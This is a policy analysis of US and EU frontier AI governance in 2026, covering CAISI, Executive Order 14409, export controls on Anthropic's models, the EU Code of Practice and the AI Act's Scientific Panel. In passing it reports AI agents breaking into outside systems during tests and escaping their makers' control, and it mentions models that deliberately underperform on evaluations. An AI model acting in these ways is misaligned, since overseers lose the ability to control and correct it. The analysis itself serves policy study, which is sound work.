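In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

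Mythos was an unusual focusing event because it had harmed nobody, and the company that built it chose when to announce it and how to describe the danger. It still reshaped the US administration's attitude to AI risk, as *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed. Ball had been an AI adviser in President Trump's White House. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a leading part in AI policy after Mythos.

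On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, evaluate their models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match President Trump's action plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails.

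A practice from the Biden years had survived and expanded from two companies to five. Its effect on the companies was probably modest. They had to show CAISI their models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the federal government had a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

The signs on access were mixed. Paul Christiano was still CAISI's head of AI safety, and his colleagues would now see more models. But in April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer's main funder is the catastrophic-risk funder Coefficient Giving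 (formerly Open Philanthropy), so the newsletter is sympathetic to CAISI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, listed the same events in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their flights. David Sacks, who had already left his post as the president's AI czar, had telephoned that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that he passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become licensing and help China take the lead. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

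President Trump signed the order twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the text nearly identical to the May draft. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days of early access, which is probably a change from the draft, since Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window. Pressure to sign came from Bessent's faction and from the populist commentator Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters, who had asked for compulsory testing, which went further than anything in the draft.

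The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to protect federal networks, hire cybersecurity specialists and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Its section on frontier models covers the same subject as Biden's order but handles it very differently.

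| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Must report large training runs and safety test results | May give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model |
| Which models | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, set through a classified process |
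| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who runs it | Commerce Department | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Compulsion | Defense Production Act | None, and the text rules out using this section for mandatory licensing |

The order therefore restored little of what frontier-risk experts had gained in 2023. It covers the danger that Mythos made vivid but omits loss of human control. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the three lead agencies must consult.

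A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise in a letter but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

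CAISI continued to publish some work, although some later accounts say it stopped altogether. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of Chinese models released in June and August, a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, guidance on responding to incidents during training, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do a task. But the recent evaluations on the list are of Chinese models. The public lost access to CAISI's findings on the American models that most worried the government, and independent experts could no longer use those findings to check what officials were telling the president.

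### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The administration compelled an AI company to restrict access to its models ten days after signing an order that promised no compulsion. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5, earlier that week. On Friday 12 June the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

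Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reported that the order came in a private "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without publishing a new rule. Schneider wrote that worry about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently prompted the letter. Later that month OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request and at first offered them only to a few partners. Officials had to approve each partner's access, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

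The restrictions on both companies ended within weeks, and the administration never published its reasons for imposing or lifting them. Writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) called this "vibe policymaking" in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*. Bailey also noted that the weakness supposedly found in Fable existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. If so, the government reacted more to the model's fame than to a new danger, as the theory of focusing events would predict.

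This was when American policy on frontier AI had its greatest effect. Two of the most capable models in the world were unavailable to anyone, at a time when the European Commission could not yet fine a company under the AI Act's rules for such models. A frightened government had acted quickly and forcefully without a new law, partly because Congress had already given officials the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main basis for American export controls.

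The episode is poor evidence that experts had regained influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on what happened. The newsletter describes a contest among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job.

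### The secret framework

At the start of August, the agencies completed the voluntary framework that President Trump's order had asked for. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

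*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Gao wrote that officials told the companies this directly and that nobody in government was solely in charge of the work. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions on such models.

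The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) described a coalition of left and right that wanted it released, and noted that mainly large companies had read it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The White House later declined to produce key documents anyway, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

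This secrecy makes the framework's effect almost impossible to judge. Companies may delay or repair models because of what the NSA finds, but outsiders can't tell. The framework probably left independent experts with less access than they had under Biden's order. The 2023 rules were public, so critics could at least argue about the threshold and the list of dangers.

### The September accord and its auditors

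On 29 September, after a summer of disclosures about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. He called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

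The accord promises four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but it set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

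On paper, the American pledges provide the auditors that frontier-risk experts had failed to get in Brussels. But the pledges are voluntary and do not require an auditor's approval before release. Auditors who depend on the company for their fees may also hesitate to criticise it. The results may become clearer in early 2027, if they are published.

Both parts of the accord could give frontier-risk experts a role again, since few other people know how to evaluate such models. So far the people in charge have come from other fields. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies.

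### Who gained a say

In the autumn the government's AI testers also moved closer to the president. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

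*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs both, since its annual allocation of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it has had no permanent director since Fall left.

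Neither the British institute nor CAISI can give orders to a company. Yet Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. An expert body can therefore have access without a statute if the government wants its advice, which counts against the view that access depends simply on legal form. The comparison also suggests that CAISI was weak partly by the administration's choice.

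Haas's link between uncertainty and expert influence helps to explain why the alarm of 2026 helped independent experts less than the alarm of 2023. In 2023 few people in government understood the problem, and outsiders such as RAND had drafts ready. By 2026 the danger looked like hacking, which the NSA understands very well, and the companies knew more about their own models than anyone outside, so officials could turn to them instead of independent experts. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened, but people with a narrower definition of the problem used it first.

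Frontier-risk experts gained less influence than their ideas did. The administration had celebrated ending Biden's order, but it later accepted testing before release and at one point blocked models outright. Some people who worried about catastrophe also had influence as employees or leaders of AI companies, and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is the clearest example. But a company that warns about its own product also has commercial interests, and the administration's hostility to Anthropic limited what the company could achieve in Washington. The evidence on access therefore only partly supports the events explanation, because alarm returned frontier risk to the policy agenda but left most independent experts outside policy discussions.

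### Voluntary and revocable policy

A defender of the legal-form explanation can accept this history and still argue that it proves the value of a statute. Everything the administration built in 2026 can be undone as quickly as it was created. A few calls on a May morning stopped an order that was about to be signed, and the president could revoke the final version at any time. The order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Companies can leave their testing agreements, and breaking the accord carries no penalty beyond embarrassment.

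Downs supports this reply with his observation that the agencies and programmes governments create during a period of alarm often outlast the public's interest. If attention always fades, experts should use the alarm to obtain something that will keep operating afterwards. European negotiators did this in 2023. American officials in 2026 produced an unpublished framework and a one-page pledge, neither of which obliges future officials to act.

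Several parties close to the events also thought Congress should be involved. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that stability would have to come from Congress. Anthropic told AP that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and to work with Congress on a public federal framework.

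But the word "voluntary" may understate the government's power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the White House was running a system of soft compliance. Once officials decide that a model threatens national security, a company cannot realistically refuse. After June, every developer knew that the government could cut off its foreign customers with a private letter. A company might well take that threat more seriously than a European fine that could be years away.

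But this kind of coercion depends on who holds office and what they currently fear. It gives independent experts no document to cite and no procedure to invoke, and officials can use it against a company they dislike. The evidence shows that alarm can change American policy without a statute, but new incidents kept the subject in the news from April to December 2026, so it is still unclear whether any of the new testing will continue once the alarm fades.

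### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump could still veto it. Subpoenas could have an effect sooner than any bill, because a committee can use one to demand the framework that the White House has refused to release.

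Proposals already exist, as Kingdon would have advised. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's present work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. A more ambitious draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to that amount every year. The draft would also move the centre out of NIST and let it license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Obernolte opposed licensing AI models in 2024, so proposing to license their auditors is a notable step for him, though a smaller one than licensing the models themselves.

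The draft stalled mainly because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. That dispute will return in 2027, and bills not passed before the new Congress begins will have to start again. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that there might be no progress for a while, until AI capabilities grow and something frightening creates sudden interest in a stronger CAISI.

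If Congress does act, how much independent experts gain will depend on the details of the law. Both proposals would leave the centre inside the Commerce Department, at least at first. A statute could make the centre hard to abolish, but unless it also protected the centre's director and right to publish, a future administration could still do what this one did in April and June 2026.

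## Who writes and supervises Europe's detailed rules

US officials kept their testing framework secret in 2026, while the European counterpart was public and written by independent experts. If frontier-risk experts have been slowly losing influence in Europe, they should have lost their say once the AI Act had passed and others began settling the details. But if their gains lasted because they were written into law, the posts and procedures in the Act should have kept them involved, even while European leaders talked mostly about competitiveness.

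### What Article 56 leaves open

Article 55 sets the duties for the most capable models but does not define a good evaluation, an acceptable risk or adequate security. Article 56 leaves these details to codes of practice, which the AI Office must help companies and others to draw up. The codes were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself.

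EU product-safety laws usually leave this kind of detail to harmonised standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. European standards bodies, such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), write these operational rules, often over several years. The Code of Practice was a quicker substitute. A company that refuses to sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

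Article 56 therefore gave both the experts and their opponents a second chance to influence the rules. The people who wrote the Code could make Article 55 require a great deal or almost nothing, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had to vote on their choice.

### The drafters

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part. Two months later, it named 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. About 1,000 others joined, including companies, campaign groups, academics and observers from national governments. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and the other participants commented on it. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three produced the Safety and Security chapter.

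| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Several of these nine people came from frontier-risk research. Bengio, who like Hinton pioneered neural networks, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Privitera was the report's lead writer. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl had worked there. The others had broader interests. Samwald studies AI in medicine, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, is best known for criticising the power of technology companies.

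The AI Office had thus put frontier-risk experts in charge of much of the text that mattered most to them. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three influential members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The drafters missed the 2 May deadline, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the Commission published the final Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

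### What a company must do under the chapter

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which contains ten commitments. For a new model, the main steps are:

1. **Framework.** The company writes a document explaining how it manages systemic risk, including when it expects to have more dangerous models. It must finish this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.
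2. **Risk identification.** The company must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
3. **Evaluation.** The company tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try at least as hard as a likely attacker to draw out dangerous abilities, and must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly.
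4. **Decision.** The company compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.
5. **Report.** The company sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the time of release. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

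Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. It can also skip the testing if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

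After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send a first report to the AI Office within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

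These commitments include part of what the Future of Life Institute failed to get into the Act, namely outside checks before release and access for independent researchers. But the evaluators cannot veto a release, and the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

Georgetown's CSET (2025) found that the chapter went far beyond companies' practices at the time. It thought defining risk tiers in advance would at least stop a company from relaxing its standards just before a launch. It was more critical of the chapter's transparency. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may learn a great deal that independent experts never see.

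### What changed between the drafts

The final chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the March draft described in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters merged several commitments, so the two versions differ less than the count suggests. Individual provisions show more clearly what the experts kept.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final chapter |
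|---|---|---|
| Risks that every company must assess | Six in November 2024, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four; automated AI research comes partly under loss of control, and discrimination is an example of a further risk to consider |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required in March 2025, with exceptions | Required, with two exceptions |
| Performance indicators | First examples in December 2024 | None |
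| Protection for staff who report risks | A separate commitment in March 2025 | One example of a "healthy risk culture" |
| Security against theft | A named RAND security level in March 2025 | A similar level of protection, described in words |

Performance indicators would have given the AI Office specific measures for checking whether a company had kept a commitment. Without them, officials must more often argue about whether a company's methods were "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art". Some precise requirements survived, such as the deadlines for incident reports. The drafters also suggested that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

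The security requirement shows expert influence unusually clearly. A company must protect its model against non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This closely follows one type of attacker described in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND had also helped draft Biden's executive order, and its ideas reached the detailed European rules after President Trump had revoked that order.

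However, a company need not follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. As open models improve, the commitment will cover fewer of the models above the computing threshold.

Civil-rights experts lost more than frontier-risk experts did. The November draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the March draft moved it to an optional list. The drafters had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But this interpretation also suited companies that wanted fewer duties and experts whose main concern was catastrophe.

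Several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen to object that the draft narrowed what they had agreed. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the Code did too little to protect reliable information. The final chapter addressed some of this criticism by requiring companies to draw on a list that includes discrimination, privacy and democratic processes when they look for further risks, though they may conclude that none of these is systemic.

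### Complaints about access

Civil society also objected to how the AI Office ran the process. Model developers attended the working groups and also met the chairs in separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified this in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its 2025 report on the drafting that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access while most other participants had little chance to speak.

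The complaint has some merit. A thousand people cannot negotiate a text together, and the companies' technical knowledge and option of refusing to sign gave them leverage that campaigners lacked. But the AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, and for the March draft the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that use the models.

Companies had the opposite complaint, that the drafters were adding duties lawmakers had not agreed to. They often objected to outside evaluation because Article 55 does not mention it. The US government also objected to the draft.

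The drafters kept the outside evaluations anyway. If companies had controlled the result, they would probably have removed this provision early. The drafters also made concessions, and it is hard to tell which they made because of lobbying and which because they thought a simpler text would work better.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

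xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported the safety commitments but thought the rest of the Code would harm innovation, and it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its decision suggests that the frontier-risk provisions were not always the hardest part of the Code for a company to accept.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. All these companies must still comply with Article 55 if their models are on the European market and pose systemic risk, but they have not promised to use the methods the experts chose.

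Companies that sign the Code also gain a continuing role. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. The drafters have no equivalent, as their appointments ended with the final text. The companies that had lobbied them continued to meet the officials who supervise the Code.

In a statement published with the chapter, the drafters called it the best framework of its kind in the world but warned that it would not be enough. They asked the Commission to review it regularly (for example, every two years), expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and create a channel for whistleblowers. They had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so they also wanted the Commission to update the computing threshold or otherwise keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

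Officials have followed only some of this advice. The AI Office now has a secure whistleblower tool, but its safety unit was less than half the recommended size in mid-2026, and the threshold has not changed.

### The Scientific Panel

The drafters had advised on the rules for less than a year, but Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a standing Scientific Panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission called for candidates in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts in June 2026, so there was no panel to give a warning during the first ten months of the general-purpose AI duties.

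*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the rules for the panel's members, who serve two-year terms that the European Commission can renew. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. During their term, members cannot work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair from among its members, but the Commission appoints them.

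Frontier-risk experts are well represented on the panel. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for strong GPAI rules. The members named by the European Commission include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research to test models for deception, Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety research group FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk of the evaluator METR. By a rough count based on members' careers, at least a dozen have worked at organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. The panel also includes specialists in law, ethics, robotics and conventional machine learning.

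Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, who helped to lead the safety chapter, are members too, so a third of the nine people who drafted it regained a formal say in how officials apply it. MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026) described his new role as building directly on his work on the Code.

The panel's most important power is the qualified alert under Article 90. It can send one if it suspects that a GPAI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The procedure has three stages:

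1. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. They need a simple majority of the panel to send it, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
2. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. It can ask for more information first, which delays the start of the two weeks.
3. The office either begins to use its powers, after informing the AI Board of national representatives, or closes the alert.

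If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. The regulation has no similar requirement for closing an alert, so officials could reject the panel's most serious warning without explaining why. Panel members are paid only for tasks the office requested, which gives them less reason to spend weeks preparing an alert of their own.

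The Commission's accounts of the panel's first months mention no alert, but they show officials using its advice. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring new models and the possibility of AI improving itself. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This meets part of the test for access, since experts had a formal role and officials put their questions to companies. A public disagreement with the Commission would be a harder test, and the panel has not yet had one.

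Its meeting on 23 November covered evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, closely matching the four compulsory risks in the Code.

### The scientific adviser and the Advisory Forum

The AI Office had still not filled its post of lead scientific adviser in May 2025. The adviser's job is to keep the office's work on general-purpose AI scientifically rigorous, especially its testing of models. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued against appointing someone from inside the EU institutions, saying they were very unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist.

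By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as an adviser. In 2024 he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper on giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, with Bengio, Max Tegmark and others. He is also on the Scientific Panel. His role includes supporting innovation and adoption as well as safety, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An adviser inside the office probably sees more than most panel members do, but has less freedom to criticise it.

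The Advisory Forum represents a wider range of interests. Its 174 members come from industry, civil society and academia, according to Global Relay's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups*. It elected two co-chairs in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who works on fundamental rights, represents non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones.

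The forum gives civil-rights experts a formal position, but they share it with business, and the forum cannot issue a qualified alert, which is a formal warning to the regulator. At the forum's November meeting, the AI Office invited members to discuss AI companions or AI agents as subjects for future advice. Frontier-risk experts are better placed, with strong representation on a smaller body that can issue these alerts.

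### A say that the Commission can withdraw

The Commission appoints the Scientific Panel's members, but they are more secure in their posts than most of their American counterparts. The Commission can dismiss them mid-term for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss them for unwelcome advice. In the US, the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days. The panel's opinions must also be public, except where they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union", the last of which is broad enough to worry about.

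The protection weakens when a term ends. The first members' terms end in mid-2028, shortly before the Commission must review the AI Office's powers and resources. A less sympathetic Commission could then replace the frontier-risk experts with equally qualified people who have other interests, without having to amend the Act or explain why it had not renewed a particular member.

The Commission could also change the panel's procedures without the Parliament's approval, because it set them in an implementing regulation, which requires only a prior opinion from a committee of national representatives. Abolishing the panel or its right to issue alerts would be much harder, because both are in the Act itself. The law therefore guarantees a panel of experts who can warn the AI Office, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be experts in frontier risk or that anyone will act on their warnings.

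The experts have kept their access partly because the law provides for a panel. Without Article 68, the Commission might never have recruited a permanent one during its campaign to simplify regulation. The Commission could still have chosen a panel with little interest in loss of control, but it chose one led by two people who have worked on the subject for years. That choice is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in the experts' influence. Alarm may have contributed, since the choice came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, although the Commission had opened the call for applications a year earlier.

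Experts have also continued to work on the details outside the panel. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist for dividing four tasks: overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them and checking that the system works. The report could make a vague commitment easier to enforce, though it adds no legal duty.

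### When a harmonised standard replaces the Code

The Code may be temporary, because Article 55 lets companies rely on a code of practice only until there is a harmonised standard. A company that follows such a standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so officials must assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. CSET used the same term for the benefit of signing the Code, but the Act reserves the formal presumption for standards. Companies would therefore have good reason to prefer a standard, especially if it required less of them.

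The AI Office would have some control over the change. In its call for participants, the AI Office (2024) said it would first assess whether a standard covered the duties adequately. It could refuse a standard that no longer required outside evaluation or that ignored loss of control, and it could consult the Scientific Panel before deciding. The drafters hoped their chapter would become a starting point for global standards. If it did, much of its content might survive.

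But different people would write the standard. European standards bodies work through committees, and many of the delegates attend as part of their jobs at companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the main European committee on AI standards represented companies or consultancies. The AI Office chose the Code's drafters and could exclude people with a conflict of interest, but it does not choose these delegates. To have a similar say in a standard, frontier-risk experts will have to join national committees and attend meetings for years, often without pay.

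## What the EU has done with its enforcement powers since August 2026

Frontier-risk experts can now warn the AI Office through the Scientific Panel, and since 2 August 2026 the office has had the power to make companies respond. Without that power, a warning would have no effect on a company. By 6 December the Commission had used its mildest power several times, sending formal questions to AI developers. It had not announced an evaluation of any model, an order to change or withdraw one, or a fine.

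### From questions to fines

Four articles of the AI Act set out the Commission's main powers over developers of GPAI models, in rising order of severity:

1. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check that a developer is complying.
2. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
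3. Article 93 lets it tell a developer to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a worrying answer to a questionnaire is not enough. Before giving such an order, officials can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the settlements that EU competition officials reach without finding that a company broke the law.

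A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €100 million it would be 15% of turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to both. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

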